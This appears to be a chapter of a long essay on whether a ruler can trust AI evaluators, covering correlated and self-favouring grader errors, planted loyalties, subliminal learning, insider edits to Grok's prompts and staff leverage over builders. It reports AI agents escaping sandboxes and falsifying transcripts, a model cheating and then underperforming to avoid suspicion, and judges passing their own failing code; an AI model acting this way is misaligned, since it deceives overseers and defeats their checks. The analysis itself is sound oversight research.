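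Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Sometimes the auditor didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate useful signals from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from them. A human auditor would probably have some of the same trouble, and a ruler with no training in the subject would have more.

So an alarm from internal inspection is a good reason to investigate further, especially if it points to a company the ruler already suspects. A clean result is much weaker evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring in general that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

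### Who has the access

A ruler can run spot checks and submit invented cases without help. The more powerful tests need the model itself, its training data or permission to retrain a copy, and the builders usually control all of these.

Even invited investigators may not get enough access. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the non-profit that had earlier reviewed Anthropic's risk report, spent six days at OpenAI with another safety organisation, Redwood Research. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and it couldn't rule out having missed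 better forgeries.

The investigators could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told them that the model wasn't available to its own researchers either, and nothing in Henry's account suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything. But the investigators had less access to the model than the losing team had in the four-team auditing game, since that team could talk to its model.

Outsiders may not even know which tests make sense. Some new designs could let models reason or communicate in a form that people can't read. Redwood Research (2026) has asked companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much their models do this. Until companies do so, a ruler who plans to rely on an evaluator's written reasoning has to ask its builders whether that reasoning is complete.

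A ruler with enough power can order the builders to hand everything over, or have a state agency build the evaluator and keep the files. Unlike an ordinary customer, the ruler then has a copy of the model that somebody else can examine and the builders can't easily change. The training data are harder to trust, since the ruler has only the builders' word that the set is complete. Another team could retrain the evaluator on the disclosed data and compare the two versions' verdicts. If the builders had left something out, the versions might disagree on cases the missing data affected. But two honest training runs also disagree on some close calls, and the team would need most of the builders' skills to tell those disagreements from ones caused by missing data.

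## Does a second evaluator from another builder give an independent check?

A ruler who can't inspect an evaluator's internals can still buy a second evaluator from a rival company and look at the items on which the two disagree. This takes much less skill than retraining a model or reading its activations, and it is one reason to buy from several suppliers. The comparison is less useful if the two evaluators make the same mistakes.

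Suppose 20,000 of the million daily items are faulty and each evaluator misses 5% of the faults, or 1,000 a day. If their errors are independent, both evaluators miss 5% of 5%, which is 0.25%, or 50 items. More generally, the share of faults that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the miss rate of each evaluator and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both evaluators miss exactly the same faults. At 0.5, the formula gives $0.0025 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.02625$, so about 2.6% of the faults, or 525 items a day, get past both.

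| Correlation between errors | Faults that both miss, per day | Faults that only one catches, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 145 | 1,710 |
| 0.5 | 525 | 950 |
| 0.9 | 905 | 190 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between their misses nearly triples the number of faults that both evaluators miss. At 0.5, the second evaluator catches fewer than half of the faults that the first one missed, although it catches 95% of all faults.

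### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

Much of the evidence on real models comes from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

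Choosing an evaluator from a different company helps only a little. In the set of 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing with others about 5 points more often. A ruler who buys the two best evaluators on the market may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

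These percentages can't be used as $\rho$ in the formula above, because they describe what two models do once both are wrong, not how often they are wrong together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA accounts for the fact that good models agree a lot simply because they are usually right. For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them.

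CAPA starts with the probabilities that the two models give to each option in a question. Multiplying the two probabilities for each option and adding up the results gives the chance that the models would pick the same answer. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If the models put average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ on the correct answer, and every question has $m$ options,

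$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar p_1)(1 - \bar p_2)}{m - 1} \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, two models that both put 80% on the correct answer to four-option questions have an expected agreement of $0.64 + 0.04/3$, or about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.80, CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent models, and a negative value means they differ more than chance predicts.

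Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and CAPA. Part of this is deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Correcting for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model from Meta as 67%. On the multiple-choice version, where the answers were known, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

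They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions didn't explain much of it. If the trend has continued, today's evaluators share more blind spots than the ones in the study. But all the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the study doesn't prove that similarity causes the generous marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody knew how to do.

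The same pattern can hurt the people whom evaluators judge. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unqualified, so not all of the gap is due to error. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't rely on the next model to correct the mistake.

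### Evaluators that favour their own family

A company that judges its own models with its own evaluators has the extra problem that the evaluators may favor those models. Anthropic tested for this in the system card for Mythos Preview. A weaker Claude model generated transcripts of an AI agent, some including unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. Other Claude models then scored how safely the agent had behaved. The instructions sometimes attributed a transcript to Claude and sometimes to another company's model, so any difference in the scores came from the label.

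Claude Haiku 4.5 scored transcripts measurably more leniently when they were labeled as Claude's, especially when reminded that it was Claude itself. Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably more lenient in three of four versions of the test. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an early version of Mythos Preview it was under 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero.

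This offers limited reassurance, because the test deliberately excluded any effect of a grader recognising or simply liking its own way of writing. A newer study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this effect matters more than the label showing who wrote an answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without being shown who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest. Revealing the names reduced the effect by about 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

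A reasonable objection to studies of this kind is that a model that writes the best answers ought to prefer them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements failed to separate this preference from bias. Ansari and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing different judges on the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the problem can distort results. Across four openly available model families, the most obvious measure of bias almost entirely reflected answer quality, with a correlation of 0.95. It made Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair. After correction, both had the same bias, and judges from all four families supported models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than other judges did.

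A likely cause of the family effect is familiarity. Judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated effect shrank by 61%. If so, the effect can occur without the evaluator identifying whose work it is reading, and hiding the names won't help.

Strict criteria don't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested models with rubrics that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to mark its own failing code as passing than failing code from unrelated models. It was also the study's most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so these errors were rare but concentrated on its own code. Perhaps a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code misunderstands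 it again when judging that code. This gives the ruler another reason not to buy the worker models and their only evaluator from the same company.

### What training data and base models pass on

Evaluators from different companies may still share an origin. Developers often train models on text that other models have written, because it is cheap and good. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) stud1es what happens when the model that wrote the training text is related to the judge. It counts the two as related if they are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

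Their main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each model wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, called students, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other. The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates that judge and another judge give the same student. The score is the difference as a percentage of that average. If a student's win rate is 64% with its own judge and 36% with the other, the average is 50% and the score is 28%.

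The scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair were about 24% and 28%, depending on the student, and those for the Llama and Gemini pair were 16% and 22%. For the GPT-4o and Llama pair they were close to zero, which Li and colleagues don't fully explain. The bias grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the related model. So if company A trained its workers partly on text from company B's models, B's evaluator may score them too high. A ruler would struggle to find this out, since most developers don't disclose their training data.

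A shared base model could also let one model pass traits to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it. In another version, the teacher had been trained to write insecure code, which had made it hostile in other ways too. A student trained on its numbers gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

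This effect, called subliminal learning, mostly did not occur when teacher and student had different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, but they reportedly started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student start identical, a small enough step of training on the teacher's output can't push the student away from what the teacher learned, and almost always pulls it closer.

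Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a lightweight training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized and vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also tended to vanish if the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. They worked only with open models, because OpenAI doesn't say how its customers' training runs work, so the result may not explain what happened with GPT-4.1. I would treat subliminal learning as a reason to ask two suppliers about their base models, but I doubt a complicated loyalty would pass from one model to another this way.

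### Accidents and planted biases

A second evaluator could still help against a corrupt builder. The correlated mistakes are accidents, and a loyalty that a builder plants in company A's evaluator probably won't exist in company B's.

Say A's evaluator passes 100 faulty applications a day as favours to a property developer, on top of its ordinary errors, and B's evaluator catches 95 of them. If the correlation between their ordinary errors is 0.5, the table gives another 950 faults a day that only one evaluator catches. About 1 in 11 of these disagreements is then a favour, compared with 1 in 10,000 items in a random spot check. False alarms on good work would make that share much smaller, but even if only 1 in 100 disagreements were a favour, the ruler would find 100 times as many favours per item read as in a random check.

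Similar evaluators are better for this purpose. At a correlation of 0.9, ordinary errors produce only 190 such disagreements, and a third of the total are favours. A ruler who worries about a corrupt builder should therefore want a second evaluator that is nearly identical to the first but made by a different builder. If the worry is honest mistakes, the second evaluator should be as different as possible.

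A second evaluator can expose favouritism in close calls, which spot checks can't. In the earlier example, A's evaluator decided 200 close calls a day in its beneficiary's favour. If B's evaluator passes about half of them, no single disagreement looks odd. But after a week A's evaluator has passed all 1,400 and B's about 700, so the beneficiary would be near the top of a list of applicants sorted by this gap.

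The claim that planted biases are independent is supported more by reasoning than by experiments, although it is consistent with the finding that subliminal learning fails between different base models. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to plant a loyalty in one company's evaluator and count how often another company's evaluator disagrees with it.

Evaluators from different suppliers can still share a bias. Two small suppliers may build on the same open model, so anyone who tampered with that model would affect both evaluators. Training data can spread a bias even between evaluators built on different base models. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), attitudes planted in training data spread to models from other families. A supplier that trains its evaluator on a rival's verdicts to save money is therefore a poor choice for checking that rival. Cloud and colleagues recommend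 that safety evaluations examine where models and data came from as well as how the models behave, and a ruler comparing suppliers could demand records of those origins.

A large gap in ability causes a different problem. Kim and colleagues found that a judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong. If B is far behind A, its evaluator will object to many of A's good verdicts. With 50,000 mistaken objections a day, the 95 favours would make up about 1 in 500 objections, and the ruler would probably have stopped listening to B's evaluator long before finding one.

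Finally, the same people may influence both companies. An intelligence service could have agents in both, or one contractor could supply both with the human comparisons that train reward models. An engineer might plant a bias in A's evaluator, then take a job at B and plant it there too. Comparing the evaluators' verdicts wouldn't reveal a bias that both shared.

### Who settles a disagreement

When two evaluators disagree, somebody or something has to decide which is right. Anthropic has had to do this with its test of political even-handedness, in which a grader compares a model's responses to pairs of requests from opposing political sides. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude gave different grades, and a manual investigation found that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but didn't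 do what the user asked, or when one side got a better argument. Claude was stricter about both.

Claude's reading sounds right to me, but the company that explained the disagreement built both the model under test and one of the two graders. Someone relying on the grades would want an explanation from another party.

Even without a second evaluator, one person's judgment can decide what a flagged transcript means. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 of Mythos Preview's test transcripts, 20 scored above the threshold for review. A researcher read those 20 and concluded that one showed deliberate underperformance. In that transcript, the model had cheated and then chosen a less impressive result to avoid suspicion, which Anthropic didn't consider a typical case of this behavior. Another reader might have counted none, or might have counted some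 of the cases where the model turned down a chance to cheat and accepted a lower score.

Instead of relying on an arbiter, the ruler could adopt a fixed rule, such as passing an item only if both evaluators pass it. A corrupt builder then couldn't push through anything that the other evaluator would stop. But if each evaluator independently fails 1% of the 980,000 good items by mistake, the rule rejects about 19,500 good items a day instead of 9,800. The rule also gives each builder a veto, so someone who wants to ruin a company needs to corrupt only one evaluator.

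A majority vote among three evaluators removes the veto. A single corrupt evaluator can then change the result only where the other two disagree. At a correlation of 0.5, they still disagree on 950 faulty items a day. Voting also reduces accidental bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five model families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased toward any of them, though some bias remained. Most of the gain came from including good judges rather than from mixing families.

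Someone still has to choose the evaluators on the committee. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A builder who can't alter any of the evaluators but can recommend which three to use may have nearly as much influence as a builder who can alter them.

If the ruler prefers a human arbiter, the arbiter will have some freedom, because people disagree too. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to compare pairs of answers and excluded one under quality rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. An arbiter who wanted to help a friend could do so in many of the remaining 134 without looking dishonest.

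An arbiter of individual cases still has less power than a builder. The arbiter sees only the disputed items and can't change a verdict on which the evaluators agree. Each ruling concerns one permit or one memo, so a second person can read the same file and decide again. The ruler can assign disputes at random and include some with known answers to test the arbiters. An arbiter needs to understand building permits but doesn't need to know how to train a language model. In terms of selectorate theory, the ruler can draw arbiters from a large pool, so none can demand much.

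A persistent pattern of disagreement needs a different kind of arbiter. If A's evaluator keeps passing one developer's applications and B's keeps failing them, someone at A could have secretly trained its evaluator to favor the developer, someone at B with a grudge could have trained the other to fail it, or the two evaluators could innocently differ in how they apply the same sentence of the rubric. To find out, somebody has to examine both evaluators and perhaps retrain one, with the same difficulties of access and skill that outside testers face. Few people can do that work, and many of them will have worked for A, for B or for a company that hopes to replace them. A ruler who relies on one such person for every diagnosis comes to depend on a new expert, who can clear a corrupt builder or condemn an honest one.

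## What technical staff can change in secret and what they can demand openly

The experts who diagnose evaluators and most of the people who build them are employees, so a ruler can watch, pay, dismiss or imprison them. How much these powers help depends on what the staff can do before the ruler uses them. Staff might secretly alter an evaluator, or they might openly refuse to work until their demands are met. Restricting access and keeping logs help against secret changes, but a ruler facing a walkout needs people who can replace the staff.

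### Grok's altered instructions

The best-known secret changes were made in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Grok was answering questions from the public, not evaluating other AI systems, but the cases show how few people it can take to change what an AI system does. A chatbot receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, and anyone with access can edit them in minutes without retraining the model. Builders can edit a judge model's rubric just as easily.

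In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI and had made the change without asking. The company removed the instruction.

A cruder change followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody edited the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok then began telling people about alleged violence against white South Africans when they had asked about something else. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification in February. By May the company had a review process for such edits, but whoever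 made this one got around it. Neowin noted that xAI didn't disclose who that was.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. Publication is the most interesting of these for a ruler, because comparing today's text with yesterday's takes no technical skill. But the reader has to trust that the published text is the text in use, and a habit that came from training won't appear in it.

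Grok 4 showed such a habit two months later. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found nothing in its instructions that told it to. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the instructions to discourage this. If that explanation is right, nobody planted the behaviour, and even a perfect log of changes would have contained no sign of it.

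People caught all three problems quickly because Grok's answers were public and, in May, absurd. An evaluator's verdicts are usually neither public nor absurd. Suppose an engineer adds a line to a permit evaluator's rubric that treats a missing fire certificate as a minor fault when a particular property developer applies. That developer is the only outsider who sees the results, and won't complain.

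### Second signatures and the people who can waive them

Software teams use separation of duties to guard against one person changing code alone. One person writes a change and a second approves it. An automatic system that neither of them controls installs only approved changes. It also logs who did what and when, and the people in the log can't edit it.

A made-up example shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose 20 builders can edit the rubric, each independently has a 2% chance of being willing to corrupt it, and each willing builder tries once. An honest approver who reads a corrupt change rejects it.

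| Rule | Chance that a corrupt change gets through |
|---|---|
| Any builder can edit alone | 33% |
| The editor picks the approver | 6% |
| Software picks the approver at random | Under 1% |
| Software picks at random, but approvers pass 30% of changes unread | 12% |

Random assignment matters for the same reason it did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat, because a corrupt editor who can choose an approver will look for a friend. The software also has to prevent editors from repeatedly withdrawing and resubmitting a change to get a friendly approver. In this example, careless approvers do far more damage than corrupt ones, and carelessness is also more likely in a busy team that reviews dozens of small edits a week.

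Anthropic's process for Claude Opus 4.6 involved many more people than the edits to Grok. As Anthropic describes it, three teams tested the model for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and AI research, and summarised their findings in a report. A separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, then wrote a critical review of the report. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. Those two decided what level of protection the model needed. The company also consulted outside experts on the final results.

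A tester who wanted to skew a result would have had to get it past critics whose job was to find fault. But all the internal critics worked for the same company, and its chief executive took part in the final decision, so the process protects against a dishonest tester much better than against a dishonest chief executive. It also requires three teams and a review group, which makes it too slow for everyday changes such as rewording one line of a rubric.

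Small edits can matter, and a public log at least lets people ask about them. Five days after publishing its account of Opus 4.6, Anthropic narrowed a promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" above a certain ability by changing the phrase to "all future frontier models". It recorded the edit in a public list of changes and said the new wording matched its original commitment, which any reader can check against the earlier document.

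Somebody can usually waive the controls, which is the harder problem. Companies keep emergency access so that engineers can fix a broken system at night, and an administrator can often change the approval rule. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends "zero-trust" governance of training systems, in which every request for access has to pass the same checks, even if it comes from an executive. Forethought also wants security that holds up against senior executives, but concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It has more confidence in safeguards that no insider can switch off alone, such as government oversight.

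Controls that bind everyone also bind the ruler, who may not want a technical committee to be able to block an order. But if the ruler can override the controls, then in practice so can anyone who convincingly claims to be acting for the ruler. The fictional chief executive of OpenBrain got his extra permissions in much this way, with a story about a confidential investigation. The ruler could insist on confirming each exception in person, but would then be approving technical changes without understanding them.

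A clerk can check whether the evaluator has changed since outsiders tested it. A standard program can reduce its files and instructions to a hash, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one letter. The ruler's office can record the hash of the tested version and compare it each morning with the hash of the version in use. The office has to run the comparison on a machine the builders don't control, and the check can't reveal corruption that was already in the tested version. Each legitimate update also needs a new round of tests.

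### A revolt at OpenAI and a petition to Washington

Staff can exert more pressure openly if enough of them act together, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

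So the staff defeated the board, which had formal authority over the company, in under five days. Conditions were unusually favourable to them. Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and the signatories wrote that it had assured them of jobs too, so they risked little by leaving. The board couldn't have replaced nine-tenths of the company's staff, and it could grant their main demand immediately by reversing a decision it had just made. Many employees also had a financial motive, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company staying intact.

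The OpenAI staff were also acting on behalf of a leader. If a ruler's builders revolt, they may well do so for a popular minister or a former boss, without wanting to rule. The staff had a say in who would control OpenAI, which slightly qualifies Weber's point that a bureaucracy works for whoever controls it.

A larger group achieved much less with an open letter in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, but in November he was still setting out what a law might contain, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The letter may have made it easier for executives to speak up, though its effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened that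 autumn.

The petitioners faced a harder task than the staff at OpenAI. They wanted a government that didn't employ them to start something new, which other countries would have to join. They were also spread over several companies. If 200 people walk out of one company, its rivals carry on and may hire them. If a ruler's evaluators come from a single team, 30 signatures from that team should therefore worry the ruler more than 1,100 from the whole industry.

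### The Defense Department's break with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic openly refused the US government's terms, and the government began replacing it as a supplier. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) describes how the Defense Department used Anthropic's model, Claude, to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven. Claude wasn't used as an evaluator there, but the dispute is the best recent test of whether a state can do without a particular builder.

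The dispute began over a contract in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow its models for all lawful uses. It was making the same demand of three other leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February that it had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to the country rather than a danger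 to it, and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without restrictions.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition.

Within hours, OpenAI had signed a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Scientific American reports that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance after Altman came under heavy pressure from inside and outside the company. OpenAI's staff and the public thus helped secure some of the limits that Anthropic had lost a contract for demanding. A ruler gains less by switching suppliers if the new supplier's staff object to the same things.

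Removing Claude took longer than signing the new deal. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relays reports that the military used Claude in operations against Iran after the president's order. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the transition, said in September that it was about 90% complete, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's story.

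So the state found that it could replace this supplier in a little over seven months, during a war, because rivals had models of similar quality and wanted the business. By the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, since any supplier might fall behind.

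How much the department lost by switching is less clear. Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was unlikely to say that the switch had gone badly. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison isn't really between models. The government also kept working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it by the spring.

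Michael's written case for the exclusion argued that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The District Court found that Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it could do neither. Once the company hands over a model, it stays the same until somebody replaces it with a new version, and Anthropic can't see the military's requests. Cloud companies and the department run their own tests on each new version before it goes into use. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

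A ruler who holds a working copy of an evaluator is therefore safe from a sudden shutdown and from secret changes after delivery. But the copy still contains whatever the builders trained into it before delivery. The builders' leverage lies in the next version, which the ruler will want once the worker models improve. In court, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to the Associated Press' *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026). But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so its only specific complaint was that it distrusted the company.

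Two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether that was enough. In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but agreed that the department could buy from whomever it liked. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The appeals ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. If so, future suppliers will have less open leverage, because Anthropic's came mostly from publicity.

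### The physicists Stalin could neither judge nor spare

Anthropic could sue the government and keep its other customers. The physicists who built the first Soviet atomic bomb, whose story the historian David Holloway tells in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), had no such protection. They worked for Stalin and Lavrentii Beria, who were ready to have people shot and could not tell good physics from bad. In August 1945 Stalin put Beria, long the head of the secret police, in charge of the project, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov as its scientific director.

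Beria did have a second source. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and spied for the Soviet Union, had passed on a detailed description of the bomb's design. Beria worried that the stolen documents might be disinformation, so Kurchatov assessed them for him. Beria could also use the documents to check his scientists' results. This resembles running two evaluators from rival builders, since Fuchs and the Soviet team could not coordinate their accounts. But Kurchatov had read the documents and could have made his reports fit them, which made the check weaker than it looks.

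Distrust also affected the product. The Soviet physicists had ideas for a better bomb, but they copied the American one first because they knew it worked and knew they might be punished if their bomb failed. Their own design, which they tested in 1951, weighed about half as much and was about twice as powerful. A frightened builder of evaluators might likewise copy a rival's well-known evaluator, even if a new one would judge the work better.

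Beria's officials also tried to check the work directly. Anatolii Aleksandrov, a physicist on the project, later recalled that a group of officials and generals visited while he was preparing the plutonium for the first bomb and asked how he knew it was plutonium. He held it to a radiation counter, which crackled, but someone suggested that it might be iron with a little plutonium rubbed on the outside. He told them to feel how warm it was, and one of them replied that anybody could heat a piece of iron. He then invited them to sit there until morning to see whether it cooled down, and they left. Their suspicions were sensible, but until that last offer they had to rely on Aleksandrov to tell them what the evidence meant.

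On 29 August 1949 the first Soviet atomic bomb exploded in Kazakhstan. Even then, by one account, Beria telephoned a physicist who had watched the American tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946 to ask whether this explosion had looked the same, and whether Kurchatov could be fooling them. A ruler can see a bomb test from several miles away, but has no equivalent way to find out before the week of a coup that an evaluator will betray them that week.

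Stalin and Beria relied on rewards as well as fear. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he needed, and promised that scientists would live well. According to a story that circulated afterwards, Beria matched each honour to the punishment he had planned if the test failed, so that people he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those he would have given long prison terms got the Order of Lenin. Holloway thinks the story may be invented but reflects the atmosphere. He also finds that many of the scientists believed their country needed the bomb. Since they wanted the project to succeed anyway, their loyalty is poor evidence that terror makes experts honest.

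Even under Stalin, experts could sometimes refuse. In 1945 Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's most famous physicists, complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He asked to leave the Soviet atomic bomb project. Stalin let him go and reportedly told Beria not to touch him. Kapitsa lost his institute the following year but survived. The project could continue without him because Kurchatov was running it.

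The physicists as a group had more power than Kapitsa. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed genetics as ideologically unacceptable, and early in 1949 they were preparing a conference that might have done the same to quantum mechanics and relativity. Beria reportedly asked Kurchatov whether those theories really were unacceptable. Kurchatov answered that if the state gave them up, it would have to give up the bomb too. The geneticists had had nothing comparable to withhold. Stalin is supposed to have told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, because "we can always shoot them later", and the conference never took place.

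### What makes a builder replaceable

The most a ruler should pay to keep a team of builders depends on what it would cost to lose them. If a day without them costs $c$, a replacement takes $T$ days to get working and the replacement itself costs $K$, then

$$\text{highest price worth paying} = cT + K$$

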